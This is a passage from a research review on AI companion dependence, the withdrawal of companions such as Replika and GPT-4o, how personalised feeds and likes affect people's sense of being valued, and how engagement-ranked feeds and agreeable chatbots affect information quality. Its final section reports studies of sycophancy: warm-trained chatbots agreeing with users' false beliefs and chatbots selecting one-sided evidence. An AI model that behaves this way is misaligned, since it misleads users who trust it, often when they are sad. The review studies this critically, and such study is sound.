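The 63% includes people who showed much milder behaviours than dependence, so it is not a rate of dependence. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a real companion, and one person qualified by asking a chatbot about its life as a spy. The next most widespread was telling it about one's private life. In 16 histories, people sought comfort from the chatbot in a way the researchers classed as emotional dependence. Having no need to talk to others appeared in five histories, and compulsive return in one. Five histories contained 61% of all the messages that showed any of the behaviours, so the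 most intense reliance was concentrated in a few people. Compulsive use would be hard to detect in this material because half of the histories with usable dates covered only a few hours.

Overreliance and harm overlap partly by definition, because the researchers counted "dependency" as a harm. They found it more often than any other harm except negative emotions. But some of the conversations are troubling however one classifies them. One woman told her AI partner, Alaric, that she felt guilty for not making more time for him and feared that he no longer cared whether she came back. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses earlier research in which people dependent on Replika felt that they had to attend to its needs and emotions, although on the dominant view it had no needs.

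### When a company takes the chatbot away

No ethics committee would let researchers take away thousands of people's companions to see how they reacted. Companies have done it several times.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Luka then removed erotic role-play from Replika everywhere, without telling users first. Companions that had flirted the day before now said "let's change the subject". In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

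De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts in Replika's Reddit communities from January and February 2023. There were about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update, and 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. The mood did not worsen in the same way over the same weeks of 2022, or after an ordinary update later in 2023, so this update almost certainly caused the shift. *Alignment Is Not Enough* reports that posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. If those are shares of the same posts, the number rose from about four to 63. That increase is large enough to take seriously, but the posts came from a small, self-selected group of users.

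The app still opened and the companion's face was the same, but many users felt that they had lost somebody. Some said their companion had been "lobotomized", and others felt rejected by it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a companion is still the same one by its personality, as they do with a relative who has dementia.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether this was more than annoyance at a worse product by asking 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing their favourite app (both 75 out of 100). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than a favourite game character (55) or brand (47), though less than a pet (75). The company's chief executive had helped recruit them through Replika's official channels, so they were probably fonder of it than most users.

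ChatGPT users went through something similar in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from those days, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. More than half fitted none of the study's categories.

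The attached users had usually lost one particular companion. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", although ChatGPT would still have answered to that name. Another wished for a chance to say goodbye. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an English-speaking user missed the "warmth and understanding" of the old model, and a Japanese user had cried all morning over the loss of a friend. Honneth ties love to particular people who cannot be replaced, and these users felt that way about a version of a product.

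Users also complained that OpenAI had given them no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai found that 52% of posts describing the change as forced or imposed also appealed to rights or fairness, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. The 52% figure is rough because it comes from only 31 posts. These posts were no more likely than the others to express grief. In Honneth's terms, the mourners had lost something like love, while the people who complained of coercion wanted respect from the company.

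OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes how users called its successors "cold" and "soulless", and cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger collection of #Keep4o posts and found that the biggest group, 30%, concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o and whether they still trusted OpenAI.

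Replika's change produced stronger signs of loss than the move to GPT-5, according to De Freitas. With both products, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show poor mental health. The reactions to these changes are good evidence that the attachment is real and that companies can hurt people by ending it. They are weaker evidence of dependence, because nobody followed the people who posted to see how long their distress lasted or whether they could manage without the chatbot.

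### Is this just ordinary attachment?

People who are close to an AI companion may object to the word "dependence". Nobody diagnoses a man who misses his wife when she is away or wants to talk to her whenever something goes wrong. Suh and colleagues cite critics who argue that researchers should not treat even intensive use of ChatGPT as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control, distress and damage to the rest of a person's life.

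Some users say a companion has made their lives better. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 American and British users into five groups by how they related to their chatbot. The closest group, about 30 people, gave almost the highest possible ratings to statements that the exchange was purposeful and enriching. They scored 6.0 out of 7 for feeling close and cared for, compared with 2.7 for the most distant group. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that the chatbot could have feelings, so most of them didn't seem deluded about what they were talking to. They also valued the chatbot for its usefulness more than any other group did.

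Group membership explained 34% of the variation in feeling close and cared for, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The survey can't establish that the companions caused the growth, because the researchers questioned people only once, and people disappointed by a companion may already have stopped using it. The researchers also did not measure dependence, so some of the users who felt closest to their companions may have been both growing and dependent, as people sometimes are in a marriage.

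The objection is right about much of the evidence. Distress at losing a companion, confiding in it and calling it a friend are all part of ordinary attachment, and researchers who count them as warning signs will find dependence almost everywhere. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, two-thirds of the people who came to want the chatbot more also came to like it more, and that evidence alone gives little reason to worry about them. But the objection doesn't apply to the other third, who came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less, or to someone who has tried to stop using one and can't.

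Even a healthy attachment to an AI companion carries a risk that friendship doesn't, because a company can change the companion for everyone at once. OpenAI gave users fifteen days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement, while Replika gave its users no notice before changing their companions.

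## How do personalised feeds affect people's sense of being seen and valued?

Some people feel that their feed knows them, though people don't usually confide in a feed. Many also care how others respond to what they post. A feed can make people feel seen by showing them posts that fit who they are. It also determines how many others see their own posts, and so how many can like or reply to them.

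Interviews suggest that a feed that fits them well makes some people feel understood and less alone, while outdated or stereotyped posts make them feel misunderstood. The evidence about likes is stronger because it includes experiments. Likes can affect how people feel and how soon they post again, but the average effects are small.

### A feed that seems to know its user

TikTok's main page, called For You, is a personalised feed of short videos, mostly by strangers. For *The Algorithmic Crystal*, Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 students in California who used it. Most, especially the heavy users, believed the feed had learned who they were from what they watched. One said it showed her "everything from the corners of my mind".

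The students wanted the feed to reflect all their interests and keep up as these changed. One 19-year-old enjoyed TikTok because it mixed theatre, pets, education and horse videos. She was using Instagram less and less because its Explore page still showed her almost nothing but Disney, which she had loved at 16, even though she had liked plenty of other things since. Relatives can also have an outdated idea of someone, but she can tell them that she has changed.

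When the researchers asked what the feed would be like as a person, several students described a people-pleaser. One compared it to the Pokémon that turns into whoever it meets. Another thought of someone who changes personality to suit each new acquaintance, and a third said it gave people what they wanted so they wouldn't leave. These students liked how well the feed fitted them, but some could see that it had no independent view of them.

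Some people treat the feed as an authority on who they are. In *Coming Out through Algorithms*, Heggestad discusses people who credit TikTok with revealing their sexuality to them, and argues that these stories give the technology too much credit. Real Life's *Mirror of Your Mind* describes users who wonder why TikTok "thinks" they are bisexual, alcoholic or the parent of two children, though many are amused because it is wrong. Users interviewed for Strecker's *Becoming Intimate with Algorithms* (2026) felt as if they were "sharing a secret with the algorithm" when their clicks revealed embarrassing tastes.

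### What does a system know if it learns from clicks?

*Beyond Our Behavior* (Greene and Shmueli, 2020) explains how a common kind of recommendation system represents people. The system turns a record of what a user has done in the app into a list of numbers, perhaps ten. It then finds the users whose lists are closest to hers and recommends things that they have chosen and she hasn't. The system can therefore identify which other users she resembles, as far as the app can record it.

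A woman who watches ten videos about family quarrels may miss her sister, be training as a mediator, or find it hard to look away. Most systems don't separate reflexive viewing from considered choices, and Greene and Shmueli call the resulting picture of a person a caricature.

They propose that designers aim for "narrative accuracy", meaning that both the data about a person and the recommendations she gets should fit her own story of who she is. She would have a say in how her clicks are interpreted, and asking her would be a form of respect in Honneth's terms.

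But people can be wrong about themselves. A few of the students Lee and colleagues studied were uncomfortable because the feed had correctly identified interests they considered unhealthy, such as snack foods. If a feed did help someone realise that she was gay, it did so by showing her things that didn't fit how she saw herself at the time. A feed that showed people only what fitted their self-image could flatter them as much as an agreeable chatbot does. It would be better to let people correct what a feed infers about them without assuming that they are always right.

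Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested how far feeds reflect what people say they value. They used a list of 19 basic values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. GPT-4o rated each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. X users then set a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), and the software ranked the posts:

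score = sum, over all values, of (slider × rating)

This is the same kind of weighted sum that platforms use, but it weights values instead of predicted clicks. If someone gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −1, a post rated 6 for caring and 2 for power scores 4.

The researchers compared 188 of these feeds, made by 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, with X's ranking of the same posts. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.06, which means the two rankings would agree on the order of a randomly chosen pair of posts about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

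X's own ranking gave most prominence to posts expressing pleasure and novelty. When people set the sliders themselves, posts expressing concern for others rose the most.

X's feed may still reflect what people value. X had already selected all the posts for these users, so the researchers tested only their order. The sliders also left out much of what makes a post worth reading, such as whether a friend wrote it. When shown both rankings without labels, participants picked out the one based on their own sliders only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People may not feel much better known by a feed built on their declared values, and the researchers did not ask whether they did.

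### Finding others, and being sorted with them

A personalised feed may matter most to people who rarely meet anyone like themselves. One student in Lee and colleagues' study was Mexican but had struggled to learn Spanish. TikTok began showing her videos by "no sabo kids", a joking name for people in the same position. She never spoke to any of them, but she enjoyed seeing so many people who loved being Mexican and couldn't speak Spanish either.

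Nobody in those videos recognised her, since they didn't know she was watching. Lee and colleagues call what she felt "mere belonging", a sense of connection to strangers through something shared. That feeling could still help her self-esteem, because she had found people who valued being Mexican and didn't think it required speaking Spanish.

The same sorting can stereotype people. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) reports interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users and a survey of 59. They had worked to build feeds that affirmed their identity, but violent videos, stereotypes and assumptions about what language they spoke kept interrupting those feeds. In *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, Black women and other Black feminine creators describe a platform that fits them into a few standard narratives about Black women.

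Other users think feeds hide people like them. *Algorithmic folk theories and identity* describes interviews with 15 American TikTok users who believed the feed suppressed posts connected with marginalised groups, including those defined by race, body size, disability, class and LGBTQ identity. The researchers called this belief the "identity strainer" theory.

In the terms used earlier, the strainer would be misrecognition by ignoring people, and the stereotyped feeds are misrecognition by reducing them to a type. More accurate classification would only partly solve the second problem. It would help someone the software had wrongly labelled, such as a woman who gets videos in Spanish because of her surname and can't understand them. But it would not help a Latina user who gets jokes about construction workers because the software correctly inferred that she is Latina. Others may find that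 no available category fits them, as when a system allows only "male" and "female".

A feed has no opinion of anyone, but its designers can still be at fault if they know it keeps showing stereotypes to one group. If years of such posts lower a user's self-esteem as contempt from other people would, the harm is much the same whether or not anyone intended it. None of these interview studies measured any effect on self-esteem.

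The interviews also can't show whether TikTok suppresses anyone. Creators upload about 34 million videos to it every day, according to *Algorithmic attention and content creation on social media platforms*, so many are bound to find few viewers. Someone whose video fails can't tell whether the software held it back because of who she is, predicted that it would bore people, or hardly tested it. To find out, researchers could post matched videos that differ only in the identity of the person on screen, and compare how many people the feed shows them to. Even if she is wrong, a person who thinks a platform is hiding her will hardly feel valued there.

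### Likes as a reward

Platforms such as Reddit and TikTok get enormous numbers of posts without paying most of the people who make them. *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) examines whether attention from others keeps people posting. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tests a more specific idea, that people learn from likes much as a rat learns to press a lever for food.

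Their model concerns how long someone waits between posts. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means going without likes. After each post, the model works out whether the result was better or worse than expected:

surprise = likes − (effort cost ÷ wait) − (average reward × wait)

It then adjusts the planned wait and the running average:

new planned wait = old planned wait + learning rate × (this wait − previous wait) × surprise

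new average = old average + learning rate × surprise

Suppose the man who built the table usually posts from his workshop every two days, but waits four days before posting the finished piece. His average reward is 5 likes a day and his effort penalty is 10, which is divided by the number of days he waits. If he gets 40 likes, the surprise is 40 − 10/4 − (5 × 4) = 17.5. Because he waited longer than last time and did better than expected, he plans to wait a little longer in future. If he gets only 12 likes, the surprise is −10.5, and he plans a shorter wait.

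The running average of likes has a different effect. When it rises, a person misses out on more likes each day they don't post, so in the long run people who get more likes should post sooner. The learning rate sets how strongly each result affects when a person posts. If it were zero, likes would make no difference.

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and three forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. On Instagram, it explained the timing of about 70% of people's posts better than a model in which each person posts at a steady average rate. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, a difference of roughly eight hours, when their average reward was high rather than low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%.

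These records can't rule out other causes. A gardener might both post more and get more likes in June because her roses are out. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes on a simulated platform for 25 minutes. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

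People differed a great deal in how they responded to likes. Lindström and colleagues sorted the users into four types, one of which hardly responded at all. People with many Instagram followers seemed to get less out of each like.

The findings show that likes work as a reward, but a reward isn't necessarily recognition. The model treats an expert's like the same as a casual user's. The researchers did not test a version in which some people's likes counted for more, so users may still care a good deal about who is judging them. Likes may also matter because people read them as a sign of acceptance. *Longitudinal effects of social media feedback on psychological distress in young adults* reports that self-esteem statistically accounted for 37% of the link between feedback and mental health, and comparison with others for 28%. This fits the theory that self-esteem reflects how far other people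 accept us, but these figures alone can't show that likes changed anyone's self-esteem.

### Are teenagers more sensitive to likes?

da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, applied the same model to the Instagram posts of 7,718 people with estimated ages of 13 to 19, and 8,895 in their thirties. The teenagers' average learning rate was 44% higher.

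That difference was only 0.08 standard deviations, because people of the same age varied so much. If the rates follow a bell curve, a random teenager would have a higher learning rate than a random adult about 52% of the time. The true gap may be wider, since the method measures individuals poorly, and random error of this kind makes groups look more alike than they are. When the researchers tested the method on simulated users whose learning rates they knew, its estimates correlated with the true rates at only 0.18. The posts also date from 2015 or earlier.

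The team then measured mood in an experiment with 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 aged 30 to 40. Participants chose memes to post, and the likes were ratings that 40 other people had given those memes earlier. The memes available in the first seven minutes had 28 to 34 likes each, and those available in the next seven had 6 to 18.

When the likes dropped, the younger group's mood fell by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale and the adults' by 2.7. By the end, the younger group felt 5.3 points worse than at the start, while the adults felt 1.2 points better. But everyone had the popular memes first, so boredom could explain some of the fall, and teenagers may tire of such a task sooner. The number of likes had no clear effect on how quickly either group posted, unlike in Lindström and colleagues' experiment.

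### Does hiding the count help?

If public like counts make people anxious, a platform could hide them. Meta's *Giving People More Control on Instagram and Facebook* (May 2021) announced that Instagram users could hide like counts on other people's posts and stop others from seeing the counts on their own posts. The same options were due on Facebook within weeks.

The artist Ben Grosser thought Instagram had designed its earlier test of hiding like counts to find little effect. In *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, he objects that the counts stayed on by default, that users could not truly hide their own likes from themselves, and that other numbers remained on the screen. Someone who can't see likes can compare comment counts instead.

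*The Uneven Benefits of Hiding Social Cues* reports a more thorough test. For three weeks, 140 people with an average age of 22 used a research app called Smolgram instead of the ordinary Instagram app, and the researchers randomly chose who would see metrics. Hiding the metrics had no clear average effect on people's mood or their sense that their lives were going well, but those without metrics felt slightly better supported by others.

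That one benefit is doubtful. The people who could see metrics happened to have more followers at the start, and when the researchers reweighted the data to correct for this, the difference could have been due to chance. They also tested six outcomes. If hiding metrics had no effect, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would look statistically significant.

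Hiding metrics seemed to lead people to view fewer photos, 49 on average compared with 88, though they used the app on about as many days. Perhaps a high count makes a photo look worth opening.

This trial was too small to settle much, and it changed only what each participant saw. The participants' friends on Instagram presumably still saw the usual numbers. If like counts disappeared for a whole school at once, pupils would also stop knowing how everyone else ranked them, which might matter more than whether they could see the numbers themselves.

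### Learning what to post

Likes could teach people what to post as well as when. If a man's careful post about joinery gets three likes and his furious one about flat-pack furniture gets ninety, he has a reason to write another furious post. Lindström and colleagues mention earlier arguments that likes encourage moral outrage, and say their findings offer a plausible mechanism. But they studied only the timing of posts, so they did not test whether this mechanism explains outrage.

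*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence from an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms, and what they wrote became less toxic. This suggests that people's tone depends partly on what a feed shows them. They may have copied the tone around them, or may just have had less to be angry about. To test whether people learn their tone from likes, researchers would have to vary how many likes people got for angry and calm posts.

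If getting likes does teach people to express outrage, the man may end up admired for something he doesn't value in himself, like the pupil praised for her handwriting instead of her prose. He could go back to posting about joinery, but he would lose most of his audience.

### Small averages and large effects

Most of the measured effects in this area are small, but as with the loneliness trials, a small average effect can include serious harm to a few people. Suppose that seeing like counts makes one person in twenty a standard deviation less happy and doesn't affect anyone else. The average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations, which a trial with 140 people would almost certainly miss, and the spread of answers would grow by only about 2%.

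The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that such a group exists. A small average could equally hide a few people who benefit a great deal, such as a teenager who finds others like herself for the first time. Lindström and colleagues' four types are some evidence that people respond differently to likes, but they describe differences in when people post, not in how they feel. Researchers could learn more by switching like counts on and off several times for the same people and checking whether the same few felt worse each time the counts came back.

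### When the followers are bots

Developers have also made social apps in which every follower is a chatbot. If the man posted his table there, he could get hundreds of admiring replies within a minute, but no person would have seen it, and the number of replies would depend only on how the developer set up the bots. On an ordinary platform, he can at least infer from forty likes that forty people paused at his photograph, if the accounts are real.

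An app full of bots might still be useful for practising an argument or thinking aloud, as a diary is, and it might also feel good. In Lindström and colleagues' meme experiment, participants posted faster when they got more likes, although the other users were fake and software set the number of likes at random. But they were meant to believe that people were responding, whereas someone who downloads a bot app knows that nobody is. The experiments on chatbot replies suggest that knowing this would make the praise less satisfying, but they tested single replies and conversations rather than a crowd. Researchers could repeat the meme experiment and tell half the participants that a program was generating the likes. If both groups still posted faster when they got more likes, the number alone would be enough to keep people posting, even when they knew that nobody had seen their posts.

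## Do engagement-ranked feeds and agreeable chatbots lower the quality of information?

The same software determines who sees a woman's posts and what she reads, and she may look up a medicine with the chatbot she turns to for comfort. In audits, engagement-ranked feeds showed people angrier, more partisan posts and fewer posts from news outlets than chronological feeds did. Chatbots trained to be warm made more factual errors, and chatbots told to agree with users made those users' political opinions more extreme. But the measured effects of feeds on people are mostly small, and it is unclear whether people believe a claim more readily because it makes them feel recognised.

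The quality of information depends on whether claims are true, whether their sources are reliable, whether posts are civil, and how wide a range of views they cover. It also depends on whether people want to see the posts, which is different from whether they click on them. A change can improve one of these and worsen another. A feed of kind posts from friends could be full of false health advice, and people may not want to read an accurate report of a murder trial.

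### What engagement ranking adds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's personalised feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets their personalised feed would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in mixed order, without knowing which feed each came from.

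Tweets in the personalised feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the personalised feed's tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

The researchers also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, people slightly preferred the personalised feed's tweets to those in the time-ordered feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted, except for political tweets.

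Milli and colleagues then worked out what a feed based on these answers would look like. It was less angry and hostile, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want might therefore make a feed calmer but narrower. This may be partly because the feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, which may have included few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming narrower.

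The best evidence about sources comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that hundreds of American users would see in X's personalised and time-ordered feeds. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the time-ordered feed but only 11% in the personalised one. Entertainment accounts had a larger share in the personalised feed (52%, compared with 42%), as did political activists (27%, compared with about 21%). These shares are a rough guide to reliability at best, because newspapers make mistakes and activists can be right. Neither team checked whether the posts were true.

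X's personalised feed favoured conservative posts for everyone, rather than simply showing each side its own views. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts that Democrats saw in the time-ordered feed and 9.3% in the personalised one. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 52.4% and 54.2%. The personalised feed also gave both groups more posts by activists on their own side.

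Both audits date from 2023, and X has changed its formula since, so the same audits might come out differently today.

### How a few keen readers can move everyone's list

A feed can become more extreme even if most of its readers are moderate. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested how this could happen. They showed 1,534 Americans lists of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions ranging from left to right. Each person clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it. Their choices then changed the order of the list for later readers.

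Each click earned an article points in the rankings:

points = (1 + bonus for a like or share) × weight

A click has a weight of 1 in the ranking for the reader's own political group (left, centre or right), and its weight in the other groups' rankings depends on how personalised the system is. The researchers compared a neutral version, in which everyone shared a single ranking and likes earned no bonus, with a personalised one. In the personalised version, each group had its own ranking, clicks from other groups counted for nothing, and a like or share earned a bonus of 100. A reader who only clicked on an article therefore gave it 1 point, while one who also shared it gave it 101.

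In an earlier test, people with strong views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else, so their favourites rose up the list in the personalised version. Moderate readers on the same side were then more likely to click on those articles. For right-leaning readers, articles from the most right-wing outlets rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2, while centrist articles fell from 2.4 to 5.5. Left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more often on articles from the far end of their own side.

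The experiment changed personalisation and the bonus together, so only the researchers' simulations show their separate effects. In the simulations, each made reading more extreme and more divided, and personalisation had the stronger effect. X has also counted some actions for far more than a like, so a bonus of 100 may be less unrealistic than it sounds.

"Extreme" is a strong word for what people clicked on, because the researchers included outlets that a news-rating website labelled "left" or "right" as well as those it labelled "far left" or "far right". They also measured clicks, and people can click on an article without believing it.

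In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, with the same posts in different positions. A post's odds of being chosen were about 40% lower in the bottom half of the ten posts than at the top, although people rarely said that position had influenced them. But people did not find a post less exaggerated or misleading when it was at the top. A feed may therefore influence people mainly through what they get to read, rather than by making them trust highly ranked posts more.

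### Does a feed change what people think?

Gauthier and colleagues also randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the personalised or time-ordered feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the time-ordered feed, those who switched ended up with opinions on policy and current events that were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those of people who didn't. For example, 25% of those who switched found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't.

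Switching from the personalised feed to the time-ordered one had no such effect, probably because the personalised feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch. This could explain why a large 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which tested turning ranking off but not on, found no change in political attitudes. But people who had chosen the time-ordered feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

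The experiment shows that a feed's selection can change people's opinions. It doesn't show whether they ended up better or worse informed, because a move to the right or left isn't in itself a fall in the quality of information.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hostile posts more directly. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 X users installed an extension that reordered their personalised feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed several of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. For a week, the extension moved them far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

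On a scale of 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than people whose feeds were unchanged, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points cooler. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version published in *Science*, reports a shift of two points in either direction. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts were also about 5 points less angry, and those who saw more were about 5 points angrier, but this had faded by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

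Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of feed had no effect on how people felt about the two parties. The two results are compatible, because Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of the hostile posts people would otherwise have seen, a much bigger change than switching between X's own feeds. Hostile posts can make people dislike their opponents a little more, but the extra hostility in X's 2023 feed may have been too small to have a measurable effect.

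### Five other ways to rank a feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of alternative ranking algorithms. For six months around the 2024 election, the researchers randomly assigned 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer to either the platforms' ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. They chose two of the alternatives themselves and three through a competition.

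The main measure of polarisation combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends in it. A negative number means the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank.

| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear change |
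| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives broke with type | No clear change |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | No clear change |
| Add News | Added news on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible outlets with different leanings | −0.044 |

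Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points, because people felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth. The effect is small despite that comparison, but a platform could apply the change to everyone at once and keep it in place. People also became slightly more trusting of others in general.

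A feed built to increase engagement isn't necessarily the one that people use most. With such changes, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

People's experiences on social media got worse. A score combining four questions about good and bad experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations. It fell most with Add News (0.068), which reduced polarisation about as much as any of the algorithms, and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). The researchers don't know why these two lowered it most, but suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike posts that contradict their views. Both algorithms also added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, which may have displaced posts they valued.

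The experiment found no measurable effect on wellbeing, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The lack of effect on news knowledge is surprising, because Add News could fill up to 15% of a person's feed with news from credible sources. Perhaps people scrolled past the news or already knew it.

The researchers could change only what people saw on a computer. Most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform that changed its own ranking might have larger effects. It might also change what people post, because those who wrote furious posts for attention would get less of it. However, only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and the result for polarisation was barely statistically significant. That result is more believable because the estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues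 found an effect of similar size.

### Warm chatbots make more mistakes

Feed experiments provide little evidence about accuracy, but researchers can test a chatbot on questions with known answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. They then tested the warm and original models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

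The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on every test. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, in medicine. That is a large increase, since the original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the worse cases.

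The gap widened when the question included something personal or a mistaken belief:

| What the user's message included | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| A statement that the user was sad | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who felt down about everything said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model replied that it was a sphere, while the warm model offered sympathy and agreed that it was flat.

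The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether any extra training would have had this effect. Those models were about as accurate as the originals, or more so. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, caused smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy.

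One possible explanation is that the models learned from text by people, who often soften the truth to be kind. Another is that the people who rate answers reward warmth even when the answer contains a mistake. Either would be a problem for companion apps, whose users often write when they are sad. However, the study used artificial messages and models that are now well behind the best available, and companies may train for warmth more carefully than the researchers did. The study also didn't test whether anyone believed the wrong answers.

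### True facts can still mislead

A chatbot can also mislead someone without saying anything false. Suppose a man thinks it equally likely that every study of a diet found that it works, or that only half did. In fact, only half did. He asks a chatbot for evidence, and it describes three real studies, all favourable. If he takes them for a fair sample, he should now be 89% sure that every study was favourable, since three out of three would be favourable only one time in eight if half the studies were unfavourable. A fair sample of three would include at least one unfavourable study seven times out of eight, which would show him that the studies disagreed.

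*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in the evidence people see. Its mathematical analysis assumes that the chatbot picks examples that would be typical if the user's theory were true, instead of examples typical of the world. Even a perfectly rational person would then grow more confident without getting closer to the truth. In an experiment where people tried to discover a hidden rule behind some numbers, those who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over the rounds. People given random examples that fit the real rule saw some that contradicted their guess.

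United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another model, in which a chatbot's agreement draws a perfectly rational user into more and more extreme beliefs. Such models show that this can happen to people who aren't gullible, but they don't show how often it happens.

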